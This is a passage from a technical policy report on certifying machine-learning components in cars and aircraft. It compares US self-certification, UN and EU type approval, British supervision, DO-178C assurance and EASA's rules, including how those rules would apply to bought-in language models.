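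None of these standards tests a driving network. They cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of 81 of them to see how they apply to automated vehicles. The closest to such a test is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which requires cars to brake for a dummy on a test track. A carmaker can meet the rule with or without a neural network and is not asked about training data.

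NHTSA plans to test how autonomous vehicles drive. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency wants to identify and measure "behavioral competencies", and hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The US Department of Transportation promises the first such standards in the national strategy described in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (September 2026). NHTSA had scheduled a request for public comment, the earliest step in rulemaking, for October.

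Objective tests have the advantage that anyone with a track can repeat them and the developer cannot explain away a failure. They are much weaker at detecting rare errors. A network that misses 3% of people has a 40% chance of completing 30 independent runs without a miss, so the network in the invented file could easily pass a track test.

If a car using the network then injures someone, NHTSA can demand the file, and it can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety. It can also dispute the certification itself, but again only after the cars are on the road. Bode (2026) reports that the agency is investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab, already in use in Austin, violates the existing standards.

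Other federal changes in 2025 and 2026 mostly loosen the rules. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human can drive. It also wants to renew its crash reporting rules for three years while requiring less of companies.

A draft bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of January 2026, would require manufacturers to complete a safety case for each version of a driving system and show it to NHTSA on request, but they would not need approval before selling the car. The law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* identifies a likely source of conflict, which is that federal standards have to be objective but the draft asks whether a car responds "appropriately" to people "likely" to be near it. NHTSA and a manufacturer could read the same safety case, disagree about whether it shows an appropriate response,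 and have no agreed way to settle the matter. Brooks (2026), in testimony to Congress, objected that the draft would allow commercial deployment without even a minimal federal evaluation.

The House committee responsible for the bill had not agreed on it by June 2026. By then, a different House committee had voted 62–2 for a bill on driverless trucks, which *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes in detail. Despite that title, the full House had not yet voted on the truck bill. It would give the Transportation Department two years to write a standard requiring a truck's safety case to show that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

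California does require permits, with separate ones for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Its Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend them, as it did with Cruise's. In April 2025 it proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles before an ordinary car could move to the next permit. Driving that distance without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that failures occur less than once in about 17,000 miles. Since July 2026, state law has also allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The SELF DRIVE draft would stop states from banning the sale of a driving system that has a safety case, although Sidley thinks states might still be able to revoke an operating licence.

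Self-certification is the fastest and cheapest of these arrangements for the manufacturer. Waymo could roll out its school bus fix within two weeks because it did not need an authority's approval for the change. But other road users bear the harm when the first good evidence of a fault is a crash.

### Type approval and the UN regulation

European countries require approval before sale. In the chain described in *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020), a government's approval authority works with a technical service, an engineering organisation such as one of Germany's TÜV companies. The technical service examines the manufacturer's evidence, and the manufacturer depends on its suppliers. The invented file might therefore start with the supplier that trained the network and pass through the carmaker before an outsider saw it.

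The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The United Nations has now prepared two instruments with a wider reach. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries, including the United States, that write their own rules from a common text. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals.

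The UN's vehicle forum adopted the global regulation on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes law for the participating countries unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft global text. The manufacturer must run a safety management system to manage safety from development to use on the road, and have that system audited internally and externally. It must also write a safety case, monitor its cars in service and report safety-relevant events. Authorities assess whether the tests and simulations are suitable, and may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

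The text has no numerical thresholds, even for requirements that sound absolute, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that both regulations rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

A self-driving car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* it may not rely on a system that modifies itself while driving. Manufacturers decide how to make the comparison with a human driver. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they would have to explain their method, and no method would be presumed better than another. One company could compare its cars'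 crash rate with that of all drivers, while another could simulate an alert driver in selected situations. Their results would not be comparable, so the authority would have to judge each on its merits.

This is the first arrangement in which an outsider must assess the tests in the invented file and can keep the car off the road. A good technical service would ask how many journeys the images came from. But the manufacturer pays the technical service and can choose which country to apply in, and the other countries generally have to accept the result. After Volkswagen's diesel fraud became public in 2015, the EU gave the Commission power to test approved cars itself and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

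Mutual recognition also concentrates the need for expertise in the countries that grant approvals. The draft of Regulation 185 sets competence requirements for approval authorities. When Switzerland asked whether these also cover authorities that only receive another country's approval, Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority granting it. This spares small countries from having to build a team of machine learning specialists. But a car approved after a weak assessment in one country can end up on roads in dozens of others, where nobody may have the expertise to notice the weakness.

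The United States helped write the global text and is expected to consider adopting it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country begins its own process and gives written reasons if it cannot adopt the rules. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the rules into federal law, but they may still influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence.

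Britain will combine approval with continuing supervision. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a self-driving vehicle and names a company that remains responsible for how it drives. The vehicle must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can demand information, issue fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and inspectors can investigate incidents without having to assign blame. Giving the regulator false safety information, or withholding it, can be a crime. Misreporting 100 journeys by honest mistake would not be a crime, but a manager who knew of the mistake and kept quiet could be prosecuted. The government plans to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

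Approval before sale protects the public earlier than recalls do, and one approval can open many markets. But it is slower and costs more at the start, and significant changes to an approved system may need a new assessment. The UN negotiations took about ten years, and governments did not hold the first workshop on applying the rules until 15 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### What "independent" means

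Independent assessors can work alongside any of these systems, but the word covers very different relationships. ISO 26262 distinguishes four grades for checks on safety work:

| Grade | Who does the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | Someone other than the author, but the standard only recommends doing the check |
| I1 | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different immediate superior |
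| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

The overall functional safety assessment requires independence level I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. Even an I3 assessor can work for the same carmaker as the developers.

EASA marks some objectives in Issue 2 to be satisfied "with independence". In DO-178C, this means that someone other than an item's developer verifies it, and that person can be a colleague. DO-178C requires independence for 30 of its 71 objectives at DAL A but only 5 of 62 at DAL C, the highest level at which EASA accepts learned components in aircraft. Developers who checked the invented test report themselves would probably repeat the assumption that led to the mistake.

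UL 4600 always requires an independent assessor, who need not be external to the developer. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, unofficial answers by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that this assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess the technical details. The assessor's report records how far the product conforms to the standard, but not the contents of the safety case, which the developer need not show to anyone else.

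The invented file could pass an audit of this kind. The claim about missed people cites a test report, the report exists, and its figure matches the claim. The auditor would find the mistake only by going beyond traceability and asking whether the evidence is strong enough.

Waymo has published more about its method than the standard requires. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company divides hazards into those from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. A "case credibility assessment" then examines the argument from the top down and the evidence from the bottom up. The safety case covers the whole ride-hailing service, including remote assistance.

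One stated purpose of publishing Waymo's methods was to reduce concern that a company reports only favourable results. The paper by Favarò and colleagues can do this only partly, because it describes the methods and not the safety case itself. Outsiders can judge whether the methods are sensible, but they cannot see what Waymo found when it applied them. Waymo also has an interest in showing that self-certification is credible, because in 2021 it proposed to regulators that manufacturers should begin by certifying their own safety cases.

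In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme. Such audits examine whether a company's procedures are sound and whether it follows them. Neither audit tested the driving network. Waymo did not publish the full audit reports or the safety case, so readers cannot tell which claims the auditors examined closely. The remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus two months later shows why outsiders would also want to know how often remote assistants make errors, though it does not discredit the audit.

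External audits are quicker than type approval and can bring in specialists whom a regulator could not hire. Their main weakness is that the developer chooses the auditor, what to audit and what to publish. TÜV companies also serve as technical services in Europe, and in that role an unfavourable conclusion can keep a car off the market. Waymo did not need a favourable audit to operate in the United States.

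### Who can judge the training data?

All these arrangements need people who can assess learning evidence they did not produce. In September 2026, EASA advised Asia-Pacific authorities to ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts may need independent assessment, but left the answers to them.

Few organisations are candidates to check the evidence. EASA developed the W-shaped process with Daedalean, a prospective applicant. Of the three partners in EASA's MLEAP research project, one belongs to Airbus and another sells a verification tool. These organisations did useful work and were often frank about its limits, but an authority that relies on such partners to judge a network built by their competitor or customer has to manage a conflict of interest.

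Some of the work needs less expertise than it seems. To check the labels in the invented file, an assessor could pick 300 images at random and look for people the labellers missed. At two minutes per image, this takes ten hours. If all 300 are labelled correctly, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the images are labelled wrongly. Finding the mistake about the 100 journeys requires some statistics and access to the journey records, but no knowledge of neural networks.

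Judging coverage is harder because it requires knowing both what happens in operation, such as ground crew crouching beside landing gear or children running out between parked cars, and whether a network is likely to treat these situations as unfamiliar. Airport staff and road safety researchers have the first kind of knowledge and machine learning engineers the second, so an authority would do better to appoint a small mixed team than to look for one expert. Assessors can check the formula behind a claimed generalisation bound in minutes, but they need knowledge of the operation to check that the test images resemble those in service.

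An authority can avoid part of the problem by testing the network on its own images. If it records 300 independent journeys at places the developer did not choose, and the network misses nobody, the authority can be 95% confident that the share of journeys with a miss is below 1%, without relying on the developer's evidence. Such a test would be affordable for cars and for many airports, but it could not establish the far lower failure rates required of critical functions. The authority would also have to keep the images secret and replace them after a failed attempt, because a developer who learns which people the network missed can train it to detect them.

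## Whether process evidence can replace review of the design

An authority can test a network on images it has kept from the developer, but no practical test can show that a function fails less than once in a billion flight hours. The same is true of conventional software, so aviation authorities infer its safety from how a team specified, reviewed and tested it. Learning assurance extends this inference to components whose logic nobody can read.

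### The case for substitution

In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) explains where the one-in-a-billion figure comes from. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If the aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none of these should ever occur, each condition can be allowed a rate of at most about one in a billion hours.

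Service experience cannot confirm such a rate in time to be useful. Rushby's slides, *Explaining Certification*, use the example of the Airbus A320 family, which had flown about 100 million hours without a catastrophic failure. That record alone is very little evidence about the next billion hours. The rest of the confidence has to come from knowing how the developers built and checked the software. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter on safety-related systems, gives this as part of the reason software standards mostly regulate development rather than the finished product.

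The record of this approach is good. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and found that no aircraft had been lost on a passenger flight because of a software failure. DO-178B preceded DO-178C and has largely the same content. The two 737 MAX crashes came later, but they resulted from failures in the requirements and the safety assessment, which DO-178 leaves to other processes.

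Supporters of replacing design review with process evidence can also argue from how pilots are licensed. An authority licenses pilots on training records and check flights, without knowing how their brains recognise a runway. By this reasoning, documented data, controlled training and thorough tests should be enough to certify a neural network.

### Why DO-178 seems to work

Regulations limit how often software may cause a failure, but the objectives in DO-178 are about correctness. Rushby asks why more checking of correctness should make failures rarer, and finds the best answer in the idea that software may be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. The probability of failure then has an upper limit:

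P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect, which sets the probability of imperfection to 1, and ask for tests showing that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Aviation authorities in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the probability of failure given imperfection to 1. The estimated probability of failure then depends only on the probability of imperfection, which each extra review slightly reduces.

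Rushby doubts that Level A software, the most critical kind, achieves a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Several incidents involved software that had flown far fewer hours than that, which suggests an overall rate of about one failure in 10 million hours, or worse. If extensive testing of whole aircraft keeps the chance that imperfect software fails below one in 1,000, Level A may reduce the chance of imperfection to only about one in 10,000.

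This argument does not work for a camera-based network, because its developers have usually seen it make errors or expect to see some with more images. The first factor is therefore 1, as in the nuclear case, and the second has to come from testing, which cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation needs. The argument could still apply to a complete system if there is some chance that conventional software around the network stops every dangerous output.

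Even for conventional software, there is little direct evidence that DO-178 is the reason for the good record. Daniels found no public data on the defect rate at Level A, on differences between the levels, or on the effect of any single objective. A 2003 study of software for the Lockheed C-130J, which Daniels cites, found no significant difference between Levels A and B in the anomalies that automatic code analysis detected. That finding is limited evidence against the standard, because DO-178B had almost as many objectives for Level B (65) as for Level A (66). Even code in the study's best-performing programming language had one anomaly per 250 lines, though many anomalies are harmless.

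Better evidence is hard to get. Companies keep their defect data private, and Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that critical software should be good enough to show no faults or failures after assurance, so there should be none to count. Graydon and Holloway of NASA write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether such standards work, or even what it means for them to work.

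Daniels proposed an experiment in which teams take an existing program such as OpenSSL, verify it to Level D, then to C, B and A, and record how many defects they find at each step. A similar experiment should be easier with neural networks, because their error rates are high enough to measure. One team could follow EASA's data and training objectives while another skipped some of them, and a third party could compare the two networks on images neither team had seen.

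Factors outside the standard may also explain much of the good record. Rushby mentions careful accident investigation, slow change from one generation of aircraft to the next, and a few suppliers with long experience and a safety culture. Daniels adds that pilots have saved aircraft when automation failed. When a faulty air data unit upset a Boeing 777 in flight, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. Most of these protections are weaker for learned components, which are new, come partly from young companies, and in some cases are meant to replace the pilot.

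In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write down the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At Level D, this argument has two main claims: the software requirements correctly refine the system requirements, and the executable program satisfies them. Planning, configuration management and quality assurance provide confidence in the evidence. Detailed design enters only at Level C, and even there they treat it as a reason for confidence rather than part of the main argument. This supports replacing design review with process evidence at Level D, where the standard never relied on a readable design.

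Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C often does not explain why its objectives are sufficient. The committee that wrote it largely agreed on which objectives were necessary, but not on why. Anyone replacing an objective therefore has to work out its purpose. Rushby gives modified condition/decision coverage as an example. This coverage requirement makes testing thorough, forces engineers to write requirements as detailed as the code, and exposes code that no requirement justifies. EASA's substitute for networks, which checks performance across pairs of operating conditions, helps with thoroughness but does little for the other two purposes.

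### What is left of the process without a readable design

Process-based assurance of conventional software consists largely of people checking the requirements, design and code for mistakes, but for a neural network it involves much less reading of the component itself.

| DO-178C activity | What happens to it | What it amounts to for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, configuration management, quality assurance | Survives | The same work, extended to data sets and training runs |
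| Review of high-level requirements | Survives | Reviewers check the function, operating conditions and data requirements |
| Review of the architecture | Survives in part | Reviewers see the layers, which reveal little about behaviour |
| Review of low-level requirements | Replaced by tests | Nobody wrote any for the weights, so developers test the trained model |
| Review of source code | Survives in part | Reviewers can read the code that runs the network, but not what the weights do |
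| Check that parameter files are correct and complete | Survives in part | A script confirms that the weights match the trained model, not that they are right |
| Tracing requirements to code | Vanishes for the weights | Engineers trace data sets to their sources instead |
| Tests against high-level requirements | Survives | Testers measure an error rate on sampled inputs |
| Tests against low-level requirements | Replaced by other tests | Testers compare the inference model with the trained model |
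| Structural coverage | Vanishes | Engineers measure coverage of the operating conditions instead |

Raising a neural network from Level C to Level B under DO-178C would add much less assurance than the same step adds for conventional code. Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of the standard includes 13 checks that someone other than the developer must perform at Level B but not at Level C. Five of them concern low-level requirements, and two concern statement and decision coverage. None of these seven can be usefully applied to a network's weights.

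Learning assurance adds new reviews of labels, data sources and the choice of operating conditions, and reviewers can find serious mistakes there. But these reviews concern what went into training, so a reviewer who approves every image and label still does not know what the network learned from them.

According to Rushby, essentially all failures of flight software come from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors. Daniels gives the example of a Lufthansa A320 that ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw, although its software correctly implemented the requirements. A defender of substitution could argue from this that code review was never critical, but it is more likely that programming errors rarely reach service because people review and test code so thoroughly. Networks also make the requirements problem worse, since training examples replace detailed requirements that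 nobody could write.

Aviation has accepted one kind of evidence in place of another before. Airbus and Dassault replaced some tests of conventional code with formal proof, and Moy, Ledinot and colleagues report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that this was cost-effective for both companies. But a proof covers every input within its assumptions, not just the inputs that someone tried in a test. Replacing design review with tests does the opposite, because it substitutes evidence that covers less.

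### One process, different models

D’Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that repeating a training process often does not produce a similar network, so the process does not always determine how a network behaves. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain but may behave differently in use.

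*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarises an experiment in which researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with the same code and data. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. They performed almost equally well on the standard test. The researchers also tested them on images with pixelation, blur or changed contrast, and on some of these tests accuracy varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than on the standard test.

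A larger model first trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern, as did models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The retinal models' results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than expected from the standard test.

These models are old, but the effect persists. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted an existing speech recognition model six times with the same 460 hours of recordings. Every run started with the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The table shows the gap between the best and worst runs in the percentage of words they got wrong.

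| Model | Runs | Gap on recordings like the training data | Gap on recordings from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 6 | 0.04 points | 8.57 points |
| 8 billion parameters | 3 | 0.06 points | 2.66 points |

For the smaller model, a team using the usual test would have chosen the run that scored best on familiar recordings, but that run scored worst on unfamiliar ones. Dropout explained little of the variation, so the main cause was probably the order of the recordings, which no requirement specifies.

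With 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed mattered less for most measures of how evenly the model served different groups of speakers. But going from 100 to 460 hours of similar, clean recordings increased the variation between seeds, as did training for three passes instead of one. Ginjala and colleagues studied only one family of models, in English, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to cameras.

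Larger models may also be more consistent across training runs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger language models trained with different random seeds became more similar again late in training, while smaller ones never did. This is only partly reassuring for safety, because the models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones, and aircraft computers often need small networks.

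Developers rarely look for this variation. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study that trained 50 versions of each medical imaging model, notes that users typically deploy a single "optimal" model without considering others that fit the data equally well. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on a planning method for end-to-end driving, reports that training such systems is highly random and that papers still commonly give one result without showing how much it varies.

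An applicant can object that assessors approve one frozen network, not every network the process might have produced. If an unlucky random seed made that network unsafe, tests in fog, glare and other adverse conditions should reveal it. This is a good answer, but it relies on test evidence. The process records of a good and a bad network could be identical except for the seed, which is an arbitrary number. The tests also reveal failures only in the conditions that someone thought to include.

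The landing project team in EASA's trial trained its network repeatedly to show that the resulting models scored alike. The speech experiment suggests also comparing such models under stress. The team could also run them on unlabelled images from real flights and look for disagreements. A disagreement means that at least one model is wrong, and it may reveal a condition that the requirements and data left unspecified.

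These results also weaken the comparison with pilots. Two networks with the same test score may have much less in common than two pilots who pass the same check flight, because the pilots have similar eyes and brains. Investigators also have decades of experience of how people fail.

### What could restore design evidence

EASA's concept paper lists limits to human understanding among the main challenges of machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants may respond by choosing a more interpretable architecture or by using heatmaps or rule extraction.

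In rule extraction, engineers fit a readable set of rules to a neural network's answers. Suppose the rules agree with the network on 98% of inputs. A reviewer can check the rules thoroughly, but the aircraft still runs the network, and the dangerous cases may be among the other 2%. If the rules are accurate enough to use, it would be safer to install them instead of the network.

Researchers can use other interpretability methods to find units inside the network that respond to a recognisable feature, such as the painted stripes at the start of a runway. They can check this by removing the stripes from the image or switching the units off. This can expose a feature the network should not rely on, but it cannot yet show that the network relies only on the right ones, because no method fully explains how a large network works. A reviewer can come much closer to a full explanation of conventional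 software by reading every line of code.

Explanations may also need repeating after each training run. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares models of similar accuracy by whether they give the same predictions and, separately, by whether they rely on the same parts of the input. An assessor should assess these separately too, since a retrained network could give the same predictions while relying on different parts of the input.

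A simpler model can make much of the design readable again. A decision tree that recommends a cruising altitude from weight, temperature and wind looks like ordinary code, so reviewers can examine every branch. They still may not know why a threshold is 60 tonnes rather than 61, but they can see what happens on either side of it. EASA reports that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which uses explicit logic and knowledge instead of learning from data.

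No readable model performs nearly as well as a neural network on camera images. Engineers can still keep the opaque part small, as in the landing system, where the network only locates the runway. This leaves the hardest part unreviewed, but the network's task is narrow and other software can check its output.

Proving that a network meets a formal specification is the closest replacement for design review, because the proof covers untested inputs even if nobody understands the weights. This already works for much of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system, but for networks that process camera images, proofs are still mostly limited to small changes to particular images. A proof also covers only the properties someone specified, while a person reading code may notice a fault that nobody was looking for.

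### When process evidence and tests are enough

One view is that process evidence and tests are sufficient if the function is not very critical. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function is a good test case for this view. It uses a small neural network, in place of a slower conventional calculation, to suggest efficient altitudes to the pilot. The FAA classified it as DAL D and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, agreed on a way to show compliance. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the data and training, and the test results.

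This list doesn't include a review of what the weights do, and this function doesn't seem to need one. A poor suggestion would probably waste some fuel, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. The team can also use the conventional calculation to produce as many correct answers for testing as it wants. Other DAL D functions may lack such a reference, but an error would still have minor consequences.

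The argument is weaker at DAL C. Testing could in principle show that the daylight landing aid meets the acceptable failure rate, but its DAL C rating depends on pilots noticing wrong guidance in time. Evidence about the model's data and training cannot confirm that they will.

On a stricter view, process evidence is acceptable only if a simpler component can stop the network's dangerous errors. Rushby gives a theoretical reason. If a monitor is simple enough to be possibly perfect, engineers can multiply the main system's failure rate by the chance that the monitor is imperfect. This avoids the assumption that the two fail independently, which engineers would need to multiply two failure rates.

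Take a taxiing network with a monitor that brakes if the aircraft strays from the centreline. Suppose the network steers dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any dangerous fault. The combined rate is at most

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million hours.

Engineers must account separately for failed brakes or a jammed GPS signal. Once they have, the fallback makes up for most of what nobody can review in the network. The same reasoning doesn't justify a pedestrian-detection network whose only monitor is another network, because the second network also makes errors and so nobody can claim that it may be perfect. On this view, the developer would have to find a simpler check or limit the vehicle to speeds and places where a missed pedestrian is very unlikely.

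The strictest view is that process evidence can never replace design evidence at the highest assurance levels. For example, if a neural network is an aircraft's only guidance for landing in fog, testing can only demonstrate a failure rate far higher than the one required. For conventional software, the possibility that the software has no faults is supposed to close that gap. It cannot do so for the network, and better records of data and training would not change this.

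This is a good reason to reject the fog landing system, but not to reject every network in a critical function. Engineers have design evidence where they can specify the correct behaviour and prove that the network follows it, which they can partly do for collision avoidance. The gap is also smaller for cars, because engineers can eventually measure the injury rate of a large fleet.

Refusing learned components a critical role can allow accidents they would have prevented, but many can help prevent accidents without such a role. Rushby credits software that warns pilots when they are nearing the ground with largely eliminating a type of crash that had caused half of all aviation deaths. The software didn't need to take control of the aircraft because pilots acted on its warnings.

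## Applying these regimes to general-purpose AI

Every learned component examined so far has one function, such as finding a runway or estimating a battery's charge. The same large language model, by contrast, can summarise a maintenance log, translate it, or write a program that breaks into the airline's computers. Models like this, called general-purpose AI, have no particular function, so they fit badly into regimes that start from a stated one.

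EASA leaves generative language models for later issues of its Concept Paper. Issue 2's rules on ready-made models are still a good starting point, because an aircraft manufacturer would almost certainly buy or download a language model rather than train one.

### Buying a language model under Issue 2

Suppose a manufacturer wants an assistant that answers pilots' questions from the aircraft's manuals. Airbus is considering uses like this. It signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May 2026, and the first two areas are documentation and pilot assistance (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*).

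EASA divides ready-made models into those the buyer has to convert for the aircraft's computer and those that arrive already converted and verified on a particular platform. A language model with published weights belongs to the first category. A model that runs on the supplier's servers fits neither, because the buyer never receives a copy to freeze and the supplier can change or withdraw the model.

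Under RU-01, the applicant assesses the impact of reusing the model before building it in. The applicant compares the model's intended behaviour, operating conditions and performance with what the new function needs, and checks that the documentation is adequate for the assurance level. A runway detector's supplier could state the distances and weather it was built for, but a language model's supplier typically describes a general assistant and lists prohibited uses, so the applicant has no ODD to compare. The applicant can write one for the assistant, such as questions in English about one aircraft type, but then has to show from scratch that the model works within it.

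Under RU-02, a functional analysis has to confirm that the model suits the constituent's requirements and architecture. Testing can show that the model finds the right passage in a manual, but it cannot produce a list of the model's other functions, because nobody specified them.

The objective that fails most clearly is RU-03, which requires the applicant to analyse the functions that the aircraft will not use and prepare to deactivate them. In conventional software, engineers can find the code for an unused function and block the path to it. A language model uses largely the same weights to read a manual and to write a poem, so it has no separate poetry function to switch off. Training it to refuse other requests helps, but the ability remains in the weights, and a user may find a phrasing that brings it back.

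The manufacturer can get much of the benefit of RU-03 by restricting the output instead. If the manuals have 4,000 numbered paragraphs, the manufacturer could let the model return only a number and have a conventional program display the approved paragraph. The assistant then cannot invent a procedure, whatever its weights contain. It can still choose the wrong paragraph, such as the steps for a different hydraulic system, but testers can measure how often. If it makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent questions, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%. However, the assistant can no longer combine two paragraphs or explain one, which is much of the reason for using a language model.

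### What the supplier's documents would have to contain

EASA lets the applicant take credit from the supplier's documentation for objectives LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11, which include the training environment, the generalisation bound, the results of training and the stability of the learning algorithm. If the documentation is insufficient, the applicant must meet the objectives directly.

That is a reasonable rule for a small image network, which the applicant could retrain. For a large language model, the applicant would need the supplier's data and enormous computing power. LM-11 is the hardest to meet, since checking the stability of training usually means training more than once. At DAL D, LM-03 and LM-04 appear to be optional, which removes two of the gaps.

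EASA is surprisingly lenient about data when an applicant buys a finished model. The data objectives then apply only to the test set, and LM-02, which sets the requirements for training, does not apply. The exemption is practical, because a buyer cannot manage data it has never seen. But EASA justifies learning assurance by arguing that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from its data and training, and the buyer may know almost nothing about either.

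The buyer also cannot easily show that the test set is independent of the training data, because language models are trained on huge collections of public text. If the testers take their questions from a published pilots' examination, the training data may include the answers. The testers should instead write new questions and keep them off the supplier's servers until the test.

A later safety assessment could also cause difficulty by raising the constituent from DAL D to DAL C. EASA lets applicants produce missing records by reverse engineering. Engineers can reconstruct detailed requirements from source code this way, but they cannot recover a list of training documents from a model's weights.

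### Fine-tuning the model

The manufacturer might also train the purchased model further on its own examples. EASA calls this transfer learning, and people who work with language models usually call it fine-tuning. RU-02 and RU-03 apply to the original model, and nearly all the data, learning and implementation objectives apply to the new training.

EASA explains transfer learning mainly using the example of image networks. The early layers of these networks learn features that many tasks share, such as edges and colours, and the final layers learn the specific task. Developers usually freeze the early layers and retrain the rest. An assessor can then at least test the retrained layers, which matter most for the new function, against data the applicant controls.

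A language model retains far more from its original training. Suppose the manufacturer fine-tunes on 5,000 examples of 500 words each, or 2.5 million words, and the supplier trained the original model on 10 trillion words. Perfect records of the fine-tuning would document about one in four million of the words used to train the model. The manufacturer could meet every data objective for its own examples and still be unable to explain a strange answer that came from the supplier's training text.

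Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of the safety-relevant properties it examined to the initial training combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning seemed to matter less. The researchers warn against assuming that this holds for other models or future versions of Gemini. If it does hold, a buyer who wants to know why a model behaves safely needs the supplier's records of training stages that ended before the sale. A buyer who fine-tunes the model may also disturb those properties, and should repeat the supplier's safety tests afterwards.

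### What EASA's 2026 draft would allow

Proposed Issue 03 would admit language models under strict criticality limits, but according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* it covers only systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do almost anything, which "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". EASA's announcement of the draft mentions neither point, so both rest on the essay. EASA's paper of September 2026 lists language models among the emerging technologies still to be discussed.

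If the essay is right, EASA would approve a general model only in a narrow role. Some developers already design for this. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews organise information and compare options, and which was one of ten finalists in a contest EASA held in September 2026. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot still makes the decisions. That limit is useful only if the pilot can recognise a bad suggestion. A pilot using the manual assistant can see whether the displayed paragraph matches the warning on the panel, but would find a fluent summary of six paragraphs much harder to check in flight.

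### Which parts carry over

The table separates a narrow deployment, such as the manual assistant, from a general assistant open to the public.

| Part of the regimes | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stated operating domain | For a narrow deployment only | Engineers can describe questions about one manual, but not everything the public may ask |
| Data coverage | For a narrow deployment only, and only for test data | The buyer can cover the manual's subjects, but cannot examine the original training data |
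| Generalisation claim | For a narrow deployment only | A bound from testing needs inputs like those in service, and the public keeps finding new uses |
| Qualification of the training environment | Fails | Training software can work perfectly and still produce a model with dangerous behaviour |
| Configuration control | Transfers | Developers can record versions, data and settings whatever the model is for |
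| Graded rigour | Transfers, on a different scale | Developers can grade what a model is able to do instead of how one function might fail |
| Safety performance indicators | Transfer where the operator can see the harm | Much of the harm from a public assistant happens outside its logs |
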